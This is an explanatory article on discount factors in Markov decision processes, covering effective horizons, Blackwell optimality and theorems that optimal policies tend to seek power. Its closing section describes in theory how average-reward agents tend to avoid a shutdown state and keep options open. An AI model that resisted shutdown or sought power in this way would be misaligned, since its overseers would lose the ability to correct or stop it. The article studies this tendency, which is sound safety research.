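# The discount factor and the pursuit of long-term reward by optimal policies in Markov decision processes

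## What a discount factor of 0.9 means, and what is being asked

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds to its actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, is largely based on this model. An MDP usually includes a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more future rewards count. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that relays a wireless signal to a crowd of users while its battery runs low. Hovering over the crowd earns the most reward now, but leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

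How far ahead an optimal agent looks at a given γ, and whether it is then pursuing a distant goal, have some bearing on AI safety. A system that plans only a few steps ahead seems less able to do large-scale harm than one that pursues distant goals.

### States, actions and rewards

An example world has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each step the agent can walk to an adjacent room or, in A and C, stay where it is. Staying earns 0.5 in A and 1 in C, and walking earns nothing.

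The rooms are the states, and staying and walking are the actions. The transitions determine where each action leads. Here each action in a given room has only one possible outcome, so the process is deterministic. In general, an action can lead to several states, each with some probability, as it would if the agent sometimes slipped and stayed where it was. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means.

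A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. With two choices in each of three rooms, there are 2³ = 8 policies. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million.

To compare policies one needs a score. If the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state when it follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state, so the same policy can be best whether the agent starts in A or in C.

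The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, characterises the optimal values:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ]

A state's value is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. At γ = 0.9, staying in C for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from B to C earns no reward, so B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. From A, walking to B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while staying for ever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Staying one step and then walking is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.79, which is also less than 8.1, so the optimal policy leaves A immediately.

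If γ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, room C is worth 2 and B is worth 1. Walking from A is worth 0.5 and staying there forever is worth 1, so the optimal policy stays.

Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After n rounds, the values are the best returns possible within n steps. At γ = 0.9, staying in A has the higher value for the first four rounds (1.72 against 1.54 for walking in the fourth), but walking is ahead in the fifth, 2.20 against 2.05. So an agent would have to plan at least five steps ahead to choose walking. Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states.

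### What γ = 0.9 weighs

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10, so an endless stream of equal rewards is worth as much as ten undiscounted ones. The discount factor is also equivalent to a 10% chance that the world ends after every step. A reward k steps away then arrives with probability 0.9ᵏ, and the agent collects ten rewards on average.

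Ten steps is a rough scale, not a cut-off. The weight of a reward halves about every 6.6 steps (ln 2 divided by ln(1/0.9)) and is still 35% of its initial value at ten steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines a more precise measure, the effective horizon, as the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen share η of the total weight remains. With geometric discounting, the kind described here, the share left after the first H steps is γᴴ, so the effective horizon is the logarithm of η to base γ, rounded up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives this formula.

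With γ = 0.9 and the present step counted as step 0, 35% of the total weight lies on steps from step 10 on, 10% on steps from step 22 on, and 1% on steps from step 44 on. So if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything from step 44 on misjudges a policy's return by at most 1% of the largest possible return.

The condition on the size of rewards matters because a large enough reward can make up for any delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 at step 44 counts for about 1 today, as much as an ordinary reward now. How far ahead the agent "looks" therefore depends on how large the rewards can get.

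### Staying or leaving

The three rooms are a case of a more general choice. An agent sits in a loop that pays r per step, and k unpaid steps away lies another loop that pays 1 per step. Staying for ever is worth r/(1−γ). Leaving is worth γᵏ/(1−γ), because the first k steps earn nothing and every later one earns 1. The common factor cancels, and the agent leaves exactly when

γᵏ > r.

The condition follows from the shares of weight above. An agent that leaves gives up a reward of r at every step for a reward of 1 from step k on, and the steps from k on carry γᵏ of the total weight. Staying for a while and then leaving always gives a return between those of leaving at once and staying forever, so it never beats the better of the two.

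At γ = 0.9, the agent leaves for a loop three steps away if its present loop gives a reward of less than 0.73, and for a loop ten steps away if its present loop gives less than 0.35. An agent whose loop gives 0.5 will travel at most six steps to another loop, and one whose loop gives 0.1 will travel at most 21.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps for a reward's weight to halve | Leaves for a loop 3 steps away if r is below | Leaves for a loop 10 steps away if r is below |
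|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same construction to argue that nobody can choose a safe discount factor without knowing the environment. With a present reward of 0.5, the agent will cross ten steps only if γ exceeds 0.933, and a hundred only if γ exceeds 0.993. As the distance grows, the range of discount factors that make the agent leave shrinks towards zero. Denis adds that practitioners mostly set γ to around 0.9, typically without giving a reason.

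Whether ten steps is a long horizon depends on how many states the environment has. In a graph of ten states, no shortest route takes more than nine steps, and with several actions in each state, most are much shorter. At γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away keeps 73% of its weight. An agent in such a graph can take nearly all of it into account, so it is fair to call the agent far-sighted, although no state is far away.

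Larger worlds can require longer horizons. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simple grid worlds with ten different discount factors. When the task was to gather 40 items scattered over a grid of 25 by 25 cells, effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best. When the agent had to reach a single goal while avoiding lava, the best horizons lay between 32 and 512 steps. In a world of four rooms with a large prize that vanished after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. A ten-step horizon falls below the best range in all three tasks, but these agents learned by trial and error, so the figures partly reflect which discount factors make learning easy. A planner with a perfect map might do best with others. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs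 a larger one. The two loops prove this, since for any fixed γ and r one can move the better loop far enough away that the agent stays where it is.

### The claim and its three readings

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reported early experimental signs that coherent policies usually "pursue long-term reward" if what they call the "discount rate" is high, for example 0.9. Roughly, they call a policy coherent if it is much more likely to result from solving a randomly drawn reward function than from picking actions at random. They were responding to the objection that a policy might maximise some reward but have aims too short-term to be worrying. Their evidence came from generated MDPs with only ten states.

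Xu and Rivera use "discount rate" to mean the discount factor, where a higher number means more patience. In economics, a discount rate measures how fast future value shrinks, so a reader who took the term in that sense would get the claim backwards. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an economic discount rate of about 11% per step. An economic rate of 90% would give a factor of 0.53 and an effective horizon of about two steps.

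"Pursue long-term reward" is harder to pin down. It could be an answer to any of three questions about the policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9:

1. Does it differ from the greedy policy, the one that takes the largest immediate reward?
2. Does it agree with the Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that stays optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1? (Every finite MDP has such a policy.)
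3. Does it look like the pursuit of a distant goal?

Comparing policies is enough to determine whether the optimal policy is greedy and whether it is Blackwell-optimal. Small examples at γ = 0.9 produce every combination of answers, including optimal policies that are both greedy and Blackwell-optimal and others that are neither.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in a loop that pays 0.5 per step, and a loop that pays 1 per step is three steps away. The agent leaves for the better loop, as would an agent with γ close to 1, whereas the greedy policy stays. If the better loop is ten steps away, the agent stays, as the greedy policy does, while the Blackwell-optimal policy still leaves. Now add a third loop that pays 0.8 per step and is three steps away in another direction. As fractions of the best possible return, staying is worth 0.5, going to the third loop 0.58 and going to the distant loop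 0.35. The agent therefore goes to the third loop, which neither the greedy policy nor the Blackwell-optimal policy would choose.

Samiei and colleagues describe a fork that gives the remaining combination. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.9 the right branch is worth 4.5, so the agent goes left. The greedy policy also goes left, but it is based only on the immediate rewards, while the agent's choice at 0.9 takes into account both the 50 and the loss that follows it.

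| Choice at γ = 0.9 | Differs from the greedy policy? | Agrees with the Blackwell-optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop paying 0.5; loop paying 1 three steps away | Yes | Yes |
| Loop paying 0.5; loop paying 1 ten steps away | No | No |
| The same, with a loop paying 0.8 three steps away | Yes | No |
| Fork with a delayed gain and loss | No | Yes |

The word "myopic" is ambiguous in the same way. Denis notes that the literature often applies it to γ = 0, and proposes extending it to every discount factor too low to yield a Blackwell-optimal policy. By that definition, 0.9 is myopic whenever the better loop is ten steps away and the current one gives a reward of 0.5. Xu and Rivera argue that myopic policies should score low on their measure, but they model myopia as greediness, meaning that the agent takes the action with the highest next-step reward. An agent can therefore be myopic by Denis's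 definition without being myopic by theirs.

### Why optimality is not enough

Whether a policy looks like the pursuit of a distant goal is a different kind of question, because an observer might see the behaviour without knowing the rewards. A natural first test is whether the policy is optimal for any reward function. Perhaps behaviour is purposeful if it maximises some reward, and aimless otherwise.

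This fails because every policy is optimal for some reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this by constructing, for any policy, a reward function that gives 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. An agent that follows the policy gets a total reward of 0, which is the maximum possible. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, since any departure from it incurs at least one penalty.

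In the three-room example, one policy moves from A to B, from B to A, and from C to B, so an agent that follows it ends up moving between A and B forever. Under the constructed reward, this policy is the unique optimum at every discount factor, including 0, though few people would call its behaviour the pursuit of a distant goal. The policy is therefore both greedy and Blackwell-optimal, but we can't tell from either property whether the behaviour serves a purpose.

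An observer also cannot infer an agent's horizon from its route alone. Suppose an agent goes from A through B to C and stays there. Under the original rewards, this took some foresight, since the agent passed up 0.5 per step to get there. But a greedy agent with γ = 0 would take the same route under a different reward function that gives a small reward for each step along the way and for staying in C.

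To draw a useful conclusion, one has to limit which reward functions count, or weigh some more heavily than others. Suppose that only one action earns a reward, either staying in A or staying in C. Then, for any γ between 0 and 1, only two of the eight policies are optimal for at least one of these reward functions. One goes to A and stays there, and the other goes to C and stays there. The pacing policy is not optimal for either reward function, as one would hope. But this result depends heavily on the restriction. If the single reward is instead for moving from A to B, pacing is optimal again because it collects that reward every second step.

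Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so Xu and Rivera draw reward functions at random and compare how often a given policy is optimal with how often it would turn up by chance. The answer to whether optimal policies at γ = 0.9 pursue distant goals therefore depends on the distribution of rewards as well as on the discount factor.

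## How the optimal policy changes as the discount factor rises from 0 to 1

If an MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its transitions and rewards stay fixed, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the same policies stay optimal throughout each interval. The optimal policies in the first interval maximize immediate reward, and those in the last are Blackwell-optimal.

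The three rooms have two such intervals. Staying in A gives half as much reward per step as staying in C, which is two steps away. The agent therefore leaves A if γ² is above 0.5, or γ above about 0.71. A discount factor of 0.9 falls in the last interval, so raising it further doesn't change the optimal policy here. Other environments have many more intervals, and the last one can begin extremely close to 1.

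### Close to zero

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the present step adds at most γ/(1−γ) to the return. So if one action's immediate reward in a state exceeds every other action's by at least g, that action is optimal whenever γ/(1−γ) < g, or equivalently γ < g/(1+g). In room A the gap is 0.5, so staying is optimal for every γ below 1/3.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that every policy that is optimal in the limit as γ falls to 0 is greedy. When there are ties, a greedy policy can fail to be optimal in this limit. In room B, both moves earn nothing, so a greedy agent may go either way, but the move to C is better for any γ above 0. Turner shows that the limit breaks ties by comparing the expected rewards at the first step, then those at the second step if the first are equal, and so on. For almost all reward functions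 there are no ties, and the greedy policies are exactly those that are optimal in the limit.

### Why there are finitely many changes

Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations, one for each state, gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference in value between two policies is also such a ratio. In room A, for example, the value of staying minus the value of leaving is (0.5 − γ²)/(1−γ).

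The difference between two policies' values at a state is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. Two policies can swap order only where this difference is zero. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many swaps. The order doesn't change above the last swap, so any policy that is optimal there stays optimal as the discount factor rises toward 1. David Blackwell used this idea in 1962 to prove that Blackwell-optimal policies exist.

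Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that with n states, the numerator of the difference between two policies' values has degree 2n−1 and always has a zero at γ = 1. The better policy can therefore change at most 2n−2 times below γ = 1, or 18 times with ten states. The limit is lower if the two policies differ in only one state. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compare such policies using a polynomial of degree at most n−1, which allows at most nine changes with ten states.

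In a construction used by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can either stay where it is for no reward or go round a loop through all n states, collecting rewards c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁. The loop is better exactly when c₀ + c₁γ + … + cₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹ is positive. Suitable rewards make this polynomial cross zero at any chosen n−1 points between 0 and 1, so with ten states the optimal policy can swap nine times.

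Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal up to γ = 1/4 and from γ = 1/2 onwards, and the second is better in between. At γ = 3/4 the third action is worth as much as the first, so a planner using that discount factor might choose the third, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier literature often overlooked this distinction.

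### How close to 1 the last change can come

If someone knew an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, they could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving the ordinary discounted problem with a γ above the bound. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove the first such bound that needs no assumption about how the states connect. The Blackwell discount factor is at most the largest γ below 1 at which the values of two policies cross. Any such crossing point and 1 are both zeros of the same polynomial, which has whole-number coefficients if the rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. Two different zeros of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. The result is that the threshold is below 1 − η, where

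η = 1 / [2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N], with N = 2n−1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4ⁿ.

Here m is the common denominator and r is the largest numerator of any reward. This η is extremely small even for tiny environments. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) and then work by Allamigeon and colleagues greatly tightened the bound. For each of the three results, the table gives the effective horizon that is guaranteed to be long enough in an MDP with ten states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

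| Bound | Deterministic transitions | Transitions that depend on fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10¹⁵⁴ steps | about 10²⁷⁴ steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 4.4 million steps | about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 1,849 steps | 946,177 steps |

Even the sharpest bound has to hold in the worst case, so it can be far from the true threshold in a particular environment. For the three rooms, the bound is 0.96 and the true threshold is 0.71. The bound is calculated after rescaling the rewards to −1, 0 and 1, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

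But some environments need very long horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues describe one in which an agent can either do nothing and get no reward, or take a gamble that gives an immediate reward of 1. After the gamble, a run of unlucky steps leads to a state that gives a reward of −1 per step forever, but any lucky step on the way returns the agent to the start. With ten states and fair coins, reaching the bad state takes nine unlucky flips in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

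At γ = 0.9, each gamble gains 1 and has an expected loss of less than 0.01, so the optimal policy is to gamble every time. An agent that always gambles is certain to reach the losing state, after 1,022 steps on average. Doing nothing becomes optimal only when γ passes about 0.998, an effective horizon of about 520 steps. Each extra state in the chain roughly doubles this horizon.

In deterministic MDPs, the horizon grows more slowly with the number of states, n. For rewards of a fixed size, Gaubert and colleagues show that it is at most of the order of exp(c√n log n) for some constant c. It can still grow faster than any power of n, since Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic cases in which it exceeds exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)) for another constant c′.

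All these bounds depend on limiting how finely rewards can differ. Without such a limit, no γ below 1 is always enough, because a nearer reward can be arbitrarily close in value to a later one. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) includes a small graph in which the later state has reward 1, and the optimal policy still goes to the nearer state if that state's reward is between γ and 1. If the nearer reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then at γ = 0.9 the policy has yet to switch to the later state in 10% of draws. In larger environments, this frequency has to be measured.

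### Policies that come back

As γ rises, the optimal policy can move away from the greedy one and then return to it. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch gives 10 now, while the right branch gives 50 one step later and takes away 50 the step after. The right branch is worth 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 8 again at γ = 0.8. At 0.2, the gain is worth only 10 and the loss takes off 2. At 0.8, the gain is worth 40 but the loss takes off 32. Of these three values, only 0.5 makes the right branch optimal, because it gives the gain enough weight and the loss little enough for the branch to be worth more than 10.

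Samiei and colleagues also consider a second choice, between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 200 four steps later. Here the optimal policy changes only once, at γ ≈ 0.47, where 200γ⁴ equals 10.

The two forks differ in how many times the step-by-step difference between their options' rewards changes sign. In the first fork, the differences are 10, −50 and 50, which change sign twice. In the second, the early option gives more reward at first and less later, so the difference changes sign once.

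If the difference in expected reward between two policies changes sign only once over time, the preference between them changes at most once as γ rises. Let dₜ be the first policy's expected reward at step t minus the second's, and suppose it is never negative before step T and never positive from T on. The first policy's total advantage is the sum of dₜγᵗ. Dividing by γᵀ gives the sum of dₜγᵗ⁻ᵀ, which has the same sign. As γ rises, the positive terms before T shrink and the negative terms after T grow in size, so the sum can cross zero at most once. The choice between two loops in the previous section is of this kind, so a higher γ can only favour leaving.

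With more changes of sign, the optimal policy can switch back and forth as the discount factor rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is an MDP with two policies that swap places at exactly those points. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while the other leads through a chain of five rewards. The two policies swap at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 if the five rewards are roughly 0.9, 1.042, −3.646, 5.208 and −2.604. Two swaps could also be at 0.89 and 0.91, in which case the policy that is optimal at 0.9 would not be optimal just below 0.89 or just above 0.91.

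In this illustration, however, the two returns never differ by more than half a per cent for γ between 0.2 and 0.8, so an agent that chose wrongly would lose almost nothing.

### Where the discount factor can matter at all

In some environments the discount factor makes no difference, whatever the rewards. Turner and colleagues characterise the deterministic environments in which it can, for rewards that depend only on which state the agent is in. Call the agent's present state s. Some reward function makes the optimal action in s depend on γ if and only if there are states x, y and z such that:

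- the agent can move from s to x and from s to y;
- it can move from y to z, but not from x to z;
- either it cannot move from s directly to z, or it can neither stay in x nor move from x to y.

The small early reward goes in state x, and the larger, later one goes in z, which the agent can reach through y. In the three rooms, s and x are A, y is B and z is C. The last condition rules out cases where the delay is pointless. Suppose the agent could go straight from s to z and could also stay in x, and that x has a higher reward than y. If going through y to z is better than staying in x forever, then going straight to z is better still, so passing through y is never optimal.

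If every state leads to every state in one step, there is no suitable z, and the best policy at any γ is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Turner suggests that such cases are rare and that the optimal policy can change with γ in the vast majority of deterministic environments.

When rewards can differ between actions as well as between states, the condition becomes much weaker: two actions in s need only lead to different states, x and y. At least one of these, say y, is not s. Suppose every action in y gives a reward of 1, the move from s to x gives 0.1, and everything else gives 0. For γ close to 0, the agent moves from s to x to get the reward of 0.1.

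At γ = 0.5, moving to y is better, because an agent in x cannot earn the large reward until it has reached y, at least one step later. Even if the agent earns 0.1 at every step on the way, moving to x yields at least 0.05 less than moving to y. So when every transition has its own reward, as in Xu and Rivera's experiment, the discount factor can matter in nearly any environment, including the one where every state leads to every other.

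### The same policy at every discount factor

An agent's complete policy and all the transition probabilities are not enough to work out the agent's discount factor if the rewards are unknown.

Let V(s) be the optimal value of each state at γ = 0.9, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Choose any other discount factor γ′ below 1 and define a new reward

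r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ × (expected V of the next state).

With reward r′ and discount factor γ′, the immediate reward for each action plus γ′ times the expected next value under V is Q(s, a), because the two terms in γ′ cancel. The maximum of Q(s, a) over actions is V(s) by definition, so V solves the new Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so V also gives the optimal values of the new problem. In both problems, an action is optimal exactly when it has the highest Q in its state, so the two problems have the same optimal policies.

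For each of four discount factors, the table shows the rewards that make the policy from the three rooms optimal. The 0.9 column holds the original rewards.

| Action | γ′ = 0 | γ′ = 0.5 | γ′ = 0.9 | γ′ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 7.79 | 3.74 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Walk from A to B | 8.10 | 3.60 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Walk from B to A | 7.29 | 3.24 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Walk from B to C | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0 | −0.90 |
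| Stay in C | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Walk from C to B | 8.10 | 3.60 | 0 | −0.81 |

In every column the optimal policy is to go to C and stay there. In the first column the reward is Q, and an agent that considers only the next reward behaves the same as one that plans with γ = 0.9. The agent doesn't need foresight because whoever set those rewards had to work out the future consequences first.

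Turner proves a similar result for rewards that depend only on the state. If one uses the optimal values at some γ as the new rewards, the greedy policies for them are exactly the policies that were optimal before. However, some of these greedy policies may not be optimal in the limit as γ falls to 0. If two actions lead to equally valuable states, a greedy agent is indifferent between them, but in the limit later rewards break the tie and may rule out one of the actions. Turner shows that this happens for almost no reward functions. A further theorem avoids the problem with a better choice of rewards. If a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function at one discount factor, then at every other discount factor, including the limits at 0 and 1, some reward function has the same optimal set.

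So any evidence about the horizon has to come from assumptions about the rewards. In the table, four of the six actions have an original reward of zero, while the other columns contain no zero rewards. An observer who thought that most actions earn nothing would have some reason to prefer γ = 0.9 to the alternatives.

### A single distant goal

An agent can pursue a distant goal even with a low discount factor. In a deterministic MDP where a single self-loop gives a reward of 1 per step and every other action gives 0, an agent that reaches the loop after k steps and stays there gets a return of γᵏ/(1−γ). For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, this return is largest when k is smallest. The optimal policy is therefore to take a shortest path to the loop and stay there, whether γ is 0.01 or 0.99, even if the loop is a thousand steps away. At γ = 0, all actions with no immediate reward are equally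 good, so an optimal policy need not head for the loop.

Turner proves the same for a reward on a single state and for any number of equally rewarded self-loops, where the agent goes to the nearest one. In all these cases, the optimal policies at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 are both Blackwell-optimal and both go to a distant goal, so this behaviour is not evidence of a long horizon.

γ matters only if the problem has some further feature, such as a conflict between near and far rewards (for example, when the agent is already in a loop that gives some reward) or uncertainty about where actions lead. Suppose a shortcut saves m steps but succeeds only with probability p, and failure leaves the agent in a dead end. The agent takes the shortcut if p is greater than γᵐ. At γ = 0.9, it accepts a risk of failure of up to 10% to save one step and up to 65% to save ten. At γ = 0.99, these limits fall to 1%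 and just under 10%. In Turner's example, a shortcut works half the time and the optimal policy changes at γ = 0.5, which matches the threshold for saving one step.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study this trade-off in tasks with a time limit and one reward for success at the end. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs take L steps on average, its return for γ close to 1 is approximately

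p − (1−γ) × p × (L−1).

The first term dominates as γ approaches 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy makes success as likely as possible and, among equally reliable policies, takes the fewest steps. With a lower γ, the optimal policy may take a quicker route that fails more often. Ayoub and colleagues apply this to language models that write out their reasoning before answering, where each step is a piece of text and the goal is a correct answer.

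The discount factor also matters if the agent ignores small differences, as any agent with limited precision must. From d steps away, the single goal is worth γᵈ times its value on arrival. If the agent ignores anything below 1% of that full value, it responds to the goal from up to 43 steps away at γ = 0.9, but only up to 6 steps at γ = 0.5 and 2 steps at γ = 0.1. In a graph of ten states, where no shortest path takes more than nine steps, this agent would notice every goal at γ = 0.9 but could miss goals more than six steps away at γ = 0.5.

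Wasting one step at a distance of d from the goal loses a fraction γᵈ(1−γ) of the goal's full value. The factor 1−γ shrinks as γ rises, so a higher γ does not make every small difference easier to notice.

| γ | The goal is worth at least 1% of its full value up to | Wasting one step costs at least 1% up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 steps away | 1 step away |
| 0.5 | 6 steps away | 5 steps away |
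| 0.9 | 43 steps away | 21 steps away |
| 0.99 | 458 steps away | no distance |

At γ = 0.99, delaying a reward by one step reduces its discounted value by 1%. An agent that treats differences of 1% or less as ties therefore has no reason to set off now instead of one step later. The same is true at every later step, so the agent may never set off and never receive the reward.

Denis raises a related problem for agents that must choose between near and far rewards. Someone who knows the exact threshold for Blackwell optimality can still end up with the wrong policy, because the two choices are worth nearly the same just above it. In the three rooms at γ = 0.72, leaving A is better than staying by less than 2% of the largest possible return. A planner that accepts errors of 2% may therefore stay in A forever and receive half as much reward per step.

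## Theorems on keeping options open when the discount factor is near 1

Almost any action can be optimal under the right reward function, but in a given environment some actions may be optimal for many more reward functions than others. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) keep the states and transitions fixed, vary the rewards, and prove that in certain environments most reward functions favour actions that keep options open. Rewards in their model depend only on the agent's current state. Some of their results hold at every discount factor. The results about where the agent finally settles hold only for an agent that maximises its average reward per step, which they treat as the case γ = 1.

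### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent can do from there on average, over reward functions drawn from some distribution. If V*(s) is the optimal value of state s and R(s) is its reward, then

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the rest into a weighted average of the rewards from the next step on, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

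Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, because the agent receives the same draw forever. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, POWER is 2/3 at every γ, because the agent gets the larger of two draws, which is 2/3 on average.

In other environments POWER depends on γ. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states, where the agent can stay in one but must leave the other after a single step. In the state where the agent can stay, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 0.588 at γ = 0.9 and 0.583 in the limit at 1. A short-sighted agent has slightly more power here than a far-sighted one because the next step is a free choice, but an agent that moves to the other state must return on the step after.

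An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average, but it may still be the worse choice for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe a small graph in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the other for two thirds. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with large gains can raise it.

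### The symmetry condition and the two theorems

Turner and colleagues compare the options that two actions offer by listing, for each policy, the discounted number of visits to every state. Each list is one option. Action a has at least as many options as action b if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option under b into an option under a. The options under a then "contain a copy" of those under b.

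The theorems' definition of "most" uses the set of reward functions produced by shuffling one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. Most reward functions favour a over b if, in every such set, at least as many functions favour a as favour b. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions.

The theorem on keeping options open applies when the options under a contain a copy of those under b and the agent has no other way to reach the states beyond a and b. Under these conditions, most reward functions favour a over b in this sense at every γ from 0 to 1. The proof swaps the rewards of the matched states, which turns any reward function that favours b into one that favours a. Each reward function that favours b therefore has its own partner that favours a, so those favouring b can't be the majority.

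Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to satisfy because the options must match step by step. Their theorem on final states has much weaker requirements. An agent that maximises average reward ignores whatever it earns on the way to the state or cycle where it ends up. If one set of these final states or cycles contains a copy of another, and the sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining cycles, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

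It follows that if the agent could settle in any of several self-loops, then for any particular one, most reward functions favour settling elsewhere. Designers often represent shutdown as a single final state, so average-reward agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions on the game's states, an average-reward agent avoids the ghost, even though few of these functions resemble the game's score. The result concerns only where agents stay, so a robot that could idle anywhere will tend not to idle in the exact centre of a room, but it may well pass through.

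### A junction with three final states

A small example shows how the tendency grows with γ. An agent has two actions. One leads directly to a final state with reward X. The other leads to a junction with reward J, from which the agent can move to any of three final states, with rewards Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. All five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

1. The single final state gives X at every step from the next one on, which is worth γX/(1−γ) today.
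2. At the junction, the agent picks the best of the three final states. Let M be the largest of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The junction side gives J once and then M forever, which is worth γJ + γ²M/(1−γ).
3. Multiplying both values by (1−γ)/γ leaves X on one side and Z = (1−γ)J + γM on the other. The junction is better exactly when X < Z.
4. Z is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A uniform X falls below any given value z in that range with probability z. The probability that the junction is better is therefore the expected value of Z.
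5. J is 1/2 on average. The largest of three uniform draws is 3/4 on average. The share of reward functions that favour the junction is

(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The share is 50% at γ = 0, 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and 75% in the limit. At γ = 0 the agent compares only X and J. Turner proves more generally that in a deterministic environment with independent, identically distributed state rewards, all actions in a state are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0. In the limit the agent compares four final states, three of which lie beyond the junction.

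For any γ above 0, the junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the single final state has 1/2. Going to the junction therefore seeks POWER to the same degree at γ = 0.01 as at γ = 0.99. The discount factor does affect the share of reward functions for which going there is optimal, which is barely more than half at γ = 0.01.

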